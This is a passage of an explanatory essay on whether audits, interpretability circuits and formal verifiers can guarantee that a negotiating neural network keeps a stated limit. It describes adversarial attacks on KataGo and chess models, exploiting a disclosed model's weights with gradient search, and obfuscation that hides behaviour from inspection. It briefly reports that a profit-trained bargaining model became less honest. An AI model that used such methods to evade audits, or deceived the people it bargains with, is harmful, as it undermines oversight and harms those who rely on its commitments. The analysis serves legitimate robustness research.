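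Search settings can matter as much as the data. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of settings for the greater-than task in a version of Llama 3.2. One of the resulting circuits had an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit. Yet six of the seven had almost the same error rate, 19% or 20%, so the researchers had no good reason to choose among those six by error rate.

Part of this instability comes from imprecise search methods. Wu and colleagues developed a method whose circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as those of the leading alternative, and often more, but the circuits still differed between wordings. In GPT-2 small, circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups with almost no overlap. In one case, the full network preferred a plural verb by 0.12 in probability, while the circuit found on a differently worded sentence preferred a singular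 verb by 0.22. Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a whole task may be unattainable because the possible wordings are endless.

The word-frequency experiments showed that two circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation, so instability alone doesn't prove that the network has several mechanisms. But Makou and colleagues also found that the scoring method can hide how incomplete a circuit is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In their experiments, this raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Auditors who report a single accuracy figure should therefore specify which connections they left on.

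They suggest searching repeatedly and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This is a sensible way to find the stable core of a mechanism, but it's poorly suited to finding exceptions. A connection that matters on one prompt in 10,000 has little effect on the average, so it would rarely be kept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that components outside a circuit may handle edge cases even when the circuit captures the main mechanism. For example, the heads that Zhang and colleagues had to restore barely affect the average IOI score, but they help determine which prompts the network gets wrong.

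## How well opponents find exceptions

The house seller can benefit from an exception only by finding it and triggering it with messages the negotiation permits. The board game Go is a good test of whether opponents can do this, because a player has at most a few hundred legal moves on any turn, the programs learn by playing to win, and the best ones are far stronger than any human.

### Beating KataGo with legal moves

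KataGo is a free Go program with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move it also searches ahead, and it plays better the more steps, or *visits*, the search takes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network, the adversary, to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. They trained the adversary as follows:

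1. They gave it random weights and had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. Before each move, the adversary searched ahead, using its own network for its own turns and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. They trained it only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. When it won often enough, they switched to a later version of KataGo or let KataGo search further.

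The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the protected version of KataGo produced a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. At ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer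 hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of a game it lost, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary is a poor Go player that amateurs beat. Likewise, the house seller may not need to negotiate better than the buyer's network, only to have a copy to practise on. Ordinary use is also weak evidence that a network has no exceptions. Enthusiasts and professionals had played KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either weakness.

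Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win none. One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

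### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the latest network, using only 32 visits per move, won all 50 test games against the original adversary. The researchers then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different version of the same attack to win 47% of 400 games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

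In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was KataGo's own approach, in networks that had received more than twice as much of this practice. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an adversary and a defender. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

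| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions (December 2023 network) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (May 2024 network) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
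| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Training KataGo on positions from known attacks protected it against those attacks but not against the next variant. The training also did not prevent a new kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and the rules then stop it from recapturing. Training the adversary that uses this attack took 6% as much computing as training the network it beat.

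The nine rounds had a similar result. With a modest amount of search, each defender usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary could still beat the last defender. A separately trained adversary also won most of its games at 512 visits, although it had never played the intermediate defenders and used less than 5% as much computing as the last defender. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but the defenders did not learn a general rule for them.

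The transformer experiment tested the KataGo developer's explanation that convolutional networks judge a group of stones by a local method that fails on large rings. The transformer program lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played it before. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from training a program only against itself.

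The defences did make attacks harder. The separate adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, adds that the ring attack on the December 2023 network succeeded in only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. Assembling that collection is difficult because finding the attacks in their nine rounds took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

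KataGo's developers could retrain their network after every attack, but a buyer who has promised to use one fixed network can't retrain theirs. If the buyer keeps the right to repair the network, the seller has to worry that the buyer will use that right to change the limit.

These attacks date from 2022 to 2024. According to KataGo's training site, the main training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026, and these are stronger than all earlier networks. The site doesn't mention any tests of them against ring attacks. The 2024 experiment suggests that the switch may not have removed the weakness, though the transformer it used was weaker than KataGo's networks at the time.

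### Cheaper searches, and a misleading probe

Later work has found failures without training an adversary. For example, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that finds situations where game-playing agents fail and doesn't need gradients.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, tested 24 chess networks with the same architecture as GPT-2. Each network predicts the next move from the list of moves so far. The attacker had to play legal moves and succeeded if the network ever replied with an illegal one. On each turn, the strongest attacker checked every legal move and played the one after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

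On test games, the networks with the most training data produced legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. One of them, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves the network rated most probable, in 67% when the opponent moved at random, and in 97% against the strongest attacker.

The length of a game explains some of this. A network with an independent 0.25% chance of error on each move has about a 16% chance of making at least one error in 70 moves. A long negotiation would give the seller a similar advantage. But length cannot explain the difference between a random opponent and a directed one.

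Another network, trained on 16 million games between people, looked much safer. The strongest attacker succeeded in fewer than 40% of games that started with ten moves from the training data, but in 86% of games that started with 60 random legal moves. The attacker therefore did better in unfamiliar positions, and a seller could similarly steer a conversation to an unusual topic.

The chess study also tested *probes*, which auditors might offer as evidence. A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activations, in this case which piece is on each square. If the network chose its moves using this internal board, an attacker should be able to cause illegal moves by making the board wrong. An attacker that tried this generally did worse than random play. When it did cause an illegal move in the networks trained on the most data, the board read by the probe correctly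 showed the move to be illegal at least 80% of the time, so the network's move did not depend on this information even though it was present.

The buyer's network could similarly contain an accurate signal that the price is above $16,000 and accept it anyway. A circuit is better evidence than a probe because researchers use ablation to test whether the circuit's components affect the output, but only on the verified distribution.

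### Negotiating models under pressure

In Go and chess, whatever hurts one player helps the other, but in a bargain, a seller could hurt the buyer by refusing every offer and gain nothing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows this in a coin-collecting game. An adversary that aimed only to lower its partner's score collected no coins, so every partner scored zero and the test gave no information about them. A version restricted to rational play avoided this self-sabotage and still found weaknesses in fixed policies.

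Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested language models as buyers of everyday products. The buyer had a secret budget $B$ and the seller had a secret cost $C$. If they agreed on a price $P$, the buyer's score was

$$\frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

When the budget was higher than the seller's cost, a buyer scored 1 for paying only that cost and 0 for paying its whole budget. Walking away scored 0, and offering more than the budget scored −1. The seller was another language model, given either neutral instructions or instructions to beg, insult the buyer, or refuse nearly everything.

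| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.067 | −0.069 |
| Qwen3-30B before training | 0.013 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 |

Liu and colleagues blame the models' weak results against begging sellers on "artificial empathy". That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.4 well, since the model did almost as badly against a neutral seller. Insults lowered its score much more than begging did. The results for the unyielding seller are harder to interpret, because a seller who refuses nearly every offer leaves any buyer with little to gain.

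The score of −0.369 is the most relevant to commitments because a budget is a limit, like the $16,000 in the house sale. A buyer could score below zero only by exceeding its budget or breaking the format rules, and never below −1, so the untrained Qwen3 must have done one or the other in at least 37% of its negotiations with the unyielding seller. With the neutral seller, it exceeded its budget about 10% of the time. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning never exceeded its budget in 512 negotiations with the same seller, but even if those negotiations were independent, its true rate could be as high as 0.6%.

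The hostile sellers followed general instructions, and nobody had optimized them against a particular buyer. Training the buyer shows how much optimization can add. Training against a seller with a fixed policy raised Qwen3's score from 0.013 to 0.766. The training evidently also helped against sellers Qwen3 had not met, since it scored 0.408 with GPT-5.4 as the seller, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer scored 0.182 against the same seller.

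This experiment could not show whether training would also find exceptions to the seller's limit, because the researchers' software intercepted any reply in which the seller went below its cost. They included this safeguard to keep the buyer from learning to exploit such concessions, which suggests they expected the seller to make some.

### Failing to use an advantage

Without special training, current models often fail to exploit much simpler advantages. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which reports 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, attributes their failures to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness.

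Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of a model negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one side a ranked list of what the other wanted. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood the list and used it early on. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. The informed sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. Requiring both sides to name a demand in return for each concession did not make the final agreements more efficient. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated them with DeepSeek-R1.

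Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found a similar pattern in five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The buyer and seller bargained over cheap goods, and one of them knew the other's limit. An uninformed buyer got 58% to 70% of the gains from trade and an uninformed seller 62% to 68%, although game theory predicts that the informed side will take most of them. In about two thirds of negotiations, the uninformed side opened with a price beyond what the other could accept, and the informed side made less demanding opening offers and conceded more.

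These findings suggest that a committer has some protection against a counterparty that uses an ordinary model to negotiate, but they are weaker evidence about one that prepares. Both studies tested whether a model benefits from knowing the other side's preferences. To find an exception, a counterparty needs to know how the other side's policy responds to particular inputs, which it can learn by trial and error. The Go adversary found a winning strategy this way, although it remained worse than an amateur at Go itself. Training can also remove the models' reluctance to press an advantage. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to maximize its profit, it became better at bargaining but less honest.

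### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

None of these studies searched for exceptions to a commitment that auditors had verified with a circuit. Such an experiment would need a network with a stated limit, a circuit that supposedly enforces it, and several teams of attackers, only some of which could see the circuit. It would show how long the limit holds and whether seeing the circuit helps the attackers.

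In the Go study, the attack came before the analysis of KataGo's activations. Wang and colleagues compared the activations on a ring position with those on the same position with one stone changed, and found a few channels in one layer that responded very differently. Without the adversary, they would not have known which positions to compare.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used a circuit to predict which inputs would mislead a model. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so each component had few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or *dense*, model of similar ability.

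In one task, the model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The researchers found that it does so in three steps:

1. It marks every opening bracket in the text.
2. An attention head averages these marks over all the text so far, and the model treats the result as the depth of nesting.
3. Another head compares this average with a threshold and calls for two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

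Because the circuit relies on an average rather than a count, the researchers predicted two mistakes. Unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average, so that the model closes a simple list with two brackets. A very long list should lower it, so that the model closes a nested list with only one. Both predictions were correct for the whole model and the isolated circuit. The second mistake also occurred in dense models of similar ability, whose circuits the researchers had not examined.

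The house seller could read the buyer's audit in the same way. Suppose the circuit compared the limit with an average of all the prices mentioned in the conversation. The description "refuses prices above $16,000" would still fit the sample negotiations, but anyone who understood the averaging would know how to mislead the network. The buyer's auditors have the same information and could find this flaw first, then repair the network or narrow the promise before the buyer committed to it.

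A circuit is less helpful for predicting mistakes that start outside it. Even in this unusually simple model, the six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace the circuit without examples of the task. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as equally capable dense models. A company that wants a capable negotiator will therefore probably use a dense model, and its auditors will understand that model less completely than these researchers understood theirs.

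### What the weights give away

The people who beat KataGo could query its network but didn't have its weights or gradients. A seller who receives the buyer's weights has both. The seller can therefore use gradients to find changes to a message that make acceptance more likely, rather than testing changes one by one. Wu and Hilton found rare outputs far more efficiently with this kind of gradient search than by random sampling. The seller can also study components that the audit left out, and can keep the weights to search again when better methods appear.

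Disclosing the network's weights gives a seller evidence that the limit holds, but also helps the seller look for ways round it. This problem is greatest when exceptions are very rare. An honest seller who samples ordinary negotiations will then find none and trust the network, while one who searches with gradients may find an exception and keep quiet about it.

Keeping the weights secret only partly solves the problem. Pelrine learned the ring attack from game records and used it against programs whose networks the adversary had never seen. If the buyer built the negotiator from a publicly available model, the seller could practise on that model and then try whatever worked on the negotiator. A buyer who withholds the weights also gives up the main evidence for the commitment.

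The cost of searching for an exception protects the buyer more when sellers have less to gain from finding one. The ring attack took about 2,200 days of computing on a single data-centre chip, which would cost far more to rent than the $1,000 at stake in the house sale. But if the same network negotiated for thousands of buyers, sellers could share one exception and recover the cost of the search many times over. The buyer's auditors would have to estimate what a search will cost for as long as the commitment lasts, including with tools invented after they sign the audit.

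## What a guarantee for every input requires

If the auditors could prove that the buyer's network has no exceptions, they wouldn't need to estimate how hard it would be to find one. The proof would have to hold for every input in a specified set $S$, and the seller could rely on it only if $S$ contained every message the seller might send.

### A matching condition and a refusal condition

Let $n(x)$ be the network's score for accepting minus its score for refusing when it receives message $x$, so that it accepts when $n(x)$ is positive. Let $c(x)$ be the same difference when the circuit runs alone. The auditors first need to show that the circuit matches the network everywhere in $S$, to within a tolerance $\delta$:

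$$|n(x)-c(x)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } x\in S$$

This matching condition doesn't contain the promise. The circuit that ignores currencies could match its network perfectly while both accept £15,000. The auditors therefore also need a refusal condition, which requires the circuit to refuse by more than the tolerance:

$$c(x)<-\delta\quad\text{for every } x\in S \text{ with a price above the limit}$$

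Together, the two conditions give $n(x)\le c(x)+\delta<0$, so the network refuses. The margin is essential. If $\delta$ is 2 and the circuit refuses a message by only 0.5, the network could accept it by as much as 1.5.

The auditors could also try to prove $n(x)<0$ directly, without the circuit. If they only need to verify the commitment, a circuit helps only if it makes the proof easier to find or check.

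If the auditors proved that the circuit matches the network on every input, it would not matter whether the circuit was the network's only mechanism. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, in which one component gives the right output by itself and so does a pair of other components. Both circuits match the network on all four possible inputs, so they never disagree.

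### How a program checks infinitely many inputs

Neural network verifiers are programs that try to prove statements about every input in a set. A query specifies a network, a condition on its inputs, and which outputs are unsafe. In the house sale, the condition would be a price above $16,000 and the unsafe output would be an acceptance. The verifier either finds an input that meets the condition and produces an unsafe output, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

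Many networks are built from ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose a tiny network computes

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

and the auditors want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding the two limits shows only that $y$ is at most 2. That bound is too loose because no single $x$ brings both units to 1. The verifier can split the range at zero. In each half, one unit is always zero and the other is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1 for all the infinitely many values of $x$.

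This method is called branch and bound. Every split can double the number of cases, so a network with 24 ReLU units could need almost 17 million. Good verifiers avoid most splits by calculating tighter bounds. But exact verification of such networks is NP-hard, as Hadad and colleagues note, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Circuits that match throughout a neighbourhood

Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to find circuits that provably satisfy the matching condition in a small region. They worked with four image networks. These classify everyday objects (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), or estimate a control value for an aircraft from pictures of a runway (TaxiNet). A verifier normally examines one network, so they joined the network and the circuit into one:

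1. They placed a copy of the circuit beside the full network and fed both the same image.
2. In the copy, they set every component outside the circuit to zero.
3. They defined a neighbourhood, consisting of all images in which no pixel differs by more than a small amount $\epsilon$ from one of three known images.
4. They asked the verifier whether any image in the neighbourhood makes the two outputs differ by more than $\delta$. For the classifiers, they compared only the scores for the correct class.

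To find a circuit, the researchers started with the full network and tried removing one component at a time. In the verified search, they kept a removal only if the verifier could prove that the remaining circuit still matched the full network. In the sampling-based search, the circuit only had to match on the three known images. They then used the verifier to test whether these circuits also matched in the whole neighbourhood.

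| Network | Components | Sampled circuit: size | Time | Matched everywhere | Verified circuit: size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The verified circuits matched in 100% of cases, which follows from how the search works. The sampled circuits' failure rate is more informative, because the test images were almost identical to the ones those circuits had already matched. For MNIST, $\epsilon$ was 0.01, which is less than three of the 255 steps between black and white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The verified circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but finding one for MNIST took about 2,000 times as long.

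The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because the sampled search didn't test any neighbouring images. Auditors who tested each removal on a few thousand altered images would probably do better, though they still couldn't rule out a mismatch. The percentages also exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

A match in this sense doesn't guarantee that the circuit and the network give the same answer, because their scores for the wrong classes could differ by any amount. In another MNIST test, the researchers used a criterion closer to a decision, requiring the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. By this standard, 73% of the sampled circuits passed, but the verified circuits were more than twice as large, averaging 12 neurons compared with 5 for the sampled circuits.

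### What happens outside the circuit

Hadad and colleagues also tested how much their results depend on setting the other components to zero. In this second kind of proof, the circuit processes a known image while the components outside it take any values they could have for any image in the neighbourhood. The adversarial test of the IOI circuit did something similar with a million pairs of prompts, but the verifier covers all possible values.

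Circuits found by replacing the other components with zeros or averages passed this test in only 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the network. The verified search again produced circuits of similar size that always passed. For MNIST they were slightly smaller, with 17 neurons compared with 19 or 20.

Such a proof would be useful to the house seller's auditors because it bounds how much the rest of the network can disturb the circuit. But it covers only disturbances that arise in the neighbourhood. If no input in $S$ mentions a medical emergency, the proof doesn't cover the components that respond to one.

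### When the circuit becomes the network

The obvious remedy is a larger neighbourhood, but when Hadad and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.05 on MNIST, none of the sampled circuits matched everywhere in it. The verified circuits grew from an average of 16 neurons to 29, out of 34, and the search took almost three times as long. (The paper gives the total as 31 neurons, but the layers have 13, 11 and 10.)

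A circuit that contains the whole network trivially satisfies the matching condition, with a tolerance of zero. The refusal condition is then the only hard part, because proving that the circuit refuses is the same task as proving that the network does. So a larger region may leave the auditors with a circuit that is correct but no simpler than the network.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, ran into the same problem in a language model about the size of GPT-2 small. One task was to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Somani searched for a circuit that always made the right choice, then tested it on prompts not used in the search. After each failure, Somani added those prompts to the search and wrote new ones for the next test.

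| Prompts used in the search | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|
| 256 | 247 of 256 |
| 512 | 255 of 256 |
| 768 | 512 of 512 |

The last circuit made no mistakes, but it used all 144 of the model's attention heads. For the similar task of closing a quotation with a single or double mark, a circuit with only 17 connections got 511 of 512 new prompts right. That is an excellent result by the standards of most interpretability studies, but the one error rules out a proof that the circuit is right on every input.

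### Changing the network until a proof works

Somani then stopped looking for a provable circuit and built one. The changes removed operations that are difficult to handle in a formal proof:

1. Somani removed the model's normalization steps, which divide by a quantity that depends on the input.
2. Short programs replaced two attention heads. Each program decides which earlier words to read from their identities and positions.
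3. Further training adjusted only the parts that read the programs' results, so it couldn't create a new route round them.

The final circuit for closing quotations has three connections. A solver proved in 67 seconds that the circuit agrees with an explicit rule on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The model predicted ordinary text slightly less well than before.

In their image experiments, Hadad and colleagues proved that circuits match their networks, but not that either gives the right answer. Somani proved that a circuit follows the right rule, and checked the full model by running it on the same prompts. Vouching for a commitment requires evidence that the circuit matches the network and evidence that it follows the right rule, both for the same set of inputs.

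The full model also contains another route to the answer. With both programs disabled, it closed the quotation correctly in 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. This redundancy is harmless on the listed prompts, but on others the second route, which the proof doesn't cover, might override the proven circuit.

Somani acknowledges that for a list this short, running the model on every prompt would be enough to check its choices. The solver adds a guarantee that the choice stays the same if each coordinate of the circuit's last internal vector changes by up to 0.01. But an opponent who sends messages can't choose that vector freely, and a new message could change it by far more. Somani also reports a counterexample outside the list.

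A solver can be useful even when no proof is possible. In a separate experiment, Somani proposed a simple rule for a quotation circuit, and the rule matched the circuit on every example in the dataset. The solver then found an input on which they differ, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The buyer's auditors could use a solver this way to correct the description in their audit before showing it to the seller.

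### Shorter proofs from an understanding of the network

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether knowing how a network works can shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences.

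The models all use much the same mechanism. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower number, and copies what it attends to. The copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7. An opponent who knew this would start with the 2,401 sequences that contain only those numbers.

The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every sequence. A shorter proof relies on attention producing a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. For the sequence 5, 20, 63, 7, it is enough to check sequences that contain 63, end in 7, and otherwise use at most one of 5 and 20. If the model gets all of these right, it also gets the original right. Even shorter proofs treat many small numbers as one case, because attention grows steadily with the size of the number.

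| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

So understanding the model reduced the work by a factor of millions, but the guarantee was weaker. The researchers tried 102 kinds of proof and found that, among proofs of similar length, a more accurate simplification of the model gave a stronger guarantee. This makes proofs a useful test of explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention two published accounts of the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. They consider compact proofs promising, though Jaburi isn't disinterested because he contributed part of a proof to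 the work by Gross and colleagues.

All the figures in the table are averages over equally likely sequences, and a model with 99.9% accuracy is still wrong on more than 10,000 of them. Like an ordinary audit, the theorem describes average performance, but it gives a certain result rather than a statistical estimate.

However, the second proof in the table also identifies a set of sequences on which the model never fails, because it counts a sequence as correct only after establishing that the model gets it right. If a committer could restrict the counterparty to that set, the average-case theorem would become a worst-case guarantee. To get the same guarantee, the house buyer would have to find a similar set of messages and stop the seller from sending any others.

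### Small errors that nobody can rule out

Gross and colleagues identify the unexplained part of a network as the main obstacle. Ordinary ablation replaces this part with averages, but a proof has to use the values that would do the most damage, because any milder assumption would leave a possible exception.

Suppose 10,000 components each add an unexplained error of up to 0.001 to a score. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel and the total is typically no more than about 0.1, but if they all have the same sign, the total can reach 10. A network that favours refusal by 1 is safe in the typical case, but a proof based only on the maximum size of each error can't rule out an acceptance.

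In models with only one attention head, Gross and colleagues tried replacing each of the matrices that determine attention with a very simple approximation. The individual errors were small, but when the researchers assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way, the upper bound on the total was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing. In a network with many layers, each layer's errors would also pass through all the later ones. The researchers suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up.

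One proposal is to replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. This is reasonable if inputs arrive at random, but a seller with the weights can look for a message on which the errors reinforce each other.

### What verifiers can already handle

The latest results of the field's annual competition support part of the argument that verifiers are improving quickly and that today's limits are temporary. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It found proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. Hadad and colleagues used the same program.

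A team at Stony Brook University took second place with a verifier that solved 3,108 problems, which they had created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. If AI can write competitive verifiers this quickly, progress may well accelerate. The competition also introduced a format that can describe several networks in one query, so auditors may soon be able to compare a circuit with its network without first joining them.

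The 94% score is for problems that researchers thought suitable for current tools, and the selection changes from year to year, so it doesn't mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks people use. One of the networks has 138 million weights, slightly more than GPT-2 small, so size alone doesn't always rule out verification. But the questions about that network concern changes to the pixels of particular images. The transformers in the competition's image-recognition benchmark have at most 76,000 weights and three layers, and no pixel may change by more than 1/255 of its range.

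Even networks trained to be easy to verify can be difficult. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 questions about six such image classifiers, and 14% of those about the hardest network. This kind of training can also produce weak classifiers. One of the six got 57% of its test images right, and the verifier could prove that the answer was both right and stable for only 35%.

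The competition's closest counterpart to the house sale is a benchmark for text. It grouped sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, with variants that had the same meaning. A language model converted each variant into a point with 30 coordinates. For each sentence, the verifier had to prove that a small network correctly classifies every point in the smallest box containing all of that sentence's variants.

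Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but it doesn't cover the language model, which might place a new phrasing of the question outside the box. In the house sale, a seller could look for a wording of "$17,000" that falls outside every box the auditors had checked.

### Trusting the proof

The seller would also have to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the program in fourth place, one from the winner and none from the runner-up. In the longer term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check, which would suit two bargainers who don't trust each other's tools.

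A correct proof may still describe a slightly different network from the one that runs. Verifiers often use exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers, and different software may round differently. When a network's scores for accepting and refusing are almost equal, rounding can decide the outcome. The auditors can deal with this by requiring a larger margin in the refusal condition, though this makes the proof harder to find.

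Deliberate concealment would be more serious. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, most cryptographers believe that any program, including a neural network, can be obfuscated so that no efficient inspection of the finished code reveals more than its input-output behaviour.

### How the work grows with the network

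Searching for a verified circuit requires many proofs. Checking the components one after another takes as many queries as there are components, and continuing until no single component can be removed may take the square of that number. A network with 1,000 components might then need a million queries, each potentially very slow.

Hadad and colleagues describe a search that needs fewer queries, which they take from work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on the computational complexity of circuit discovery. It repeatedly halves the range of components under consideration, so about ten queries are enough for 1,000 components. The resulting circuit satisfies the matching condition but may include many unnecessary parts. Finding the smallest such circuit is much harder. One of their methods collects sets of components whose removal breaks the match, then reduces the task to another NP-hard problem.

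A commitment doesn't require the smallest circuit, so the buyer could accept the search that needs fewer queries, though each query would be just as hard. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that verified circuit discovery and compact proofs still work only on small models, because their techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers.

### Naming every conversation

The images produced by changing each pixel slightly form a natural and precisely defined neighbourhood. Conversations have no obvious equivalent, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and translating the whole sentence can preserve it. A set such as "all reasonable messages from a seller" has no formal definition, and the seller could send an unreasonable message anyway.

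The auditors could instead take $S$ to be every token sequence that fits into the network's input. That set is easy to define and contains everything the seller can send. For GPT-2 small, which reads up to 1,024 tokens, it has about $10^{4814}$ members. A verifier wouldn't have to check each one, just as it doesn't check every point between −1 and 1, but it would need bounds that stay tight across very different kinds of text.

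When the input is simple, verifiers can sometimes cover everything an opponent could do. One of the competition's benchmarks uses control systems whose whole state is two to six numbers, and the verifier has to prove that a safety condition holds in every state within fixed limits. A negotiation would have similarly simple input if the seller could submit only a price, a delivery date and a deposit.

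The refusal condition itself is hard to write down for free text. It applies to messages "with a price above the limit", and a verifier needs a formula to identify them. The formula would have to recognize "seventeen grand", a price in pounds, and an offer of $16,000 if the buyer also pays for a new boiler.

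## Assurance short of a guarantee for every input

No current verifier can prove how a language model will respond to everything a seller might write, so the house buyer will have to offer weaker assurance than a proof. The buyer could offer an estimate of how often the network would accept a price above the limit, even if this happens too rarely to show up in any sample of practical size.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

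The search methods that Wu and Hilton tested can estimate how often a model produces a rare output only if they find inputs that produce it. *Activation extrapolation*, which they also tried, needs no such input:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the internal vector from which it calculates its final scores.
2. Split each vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs.
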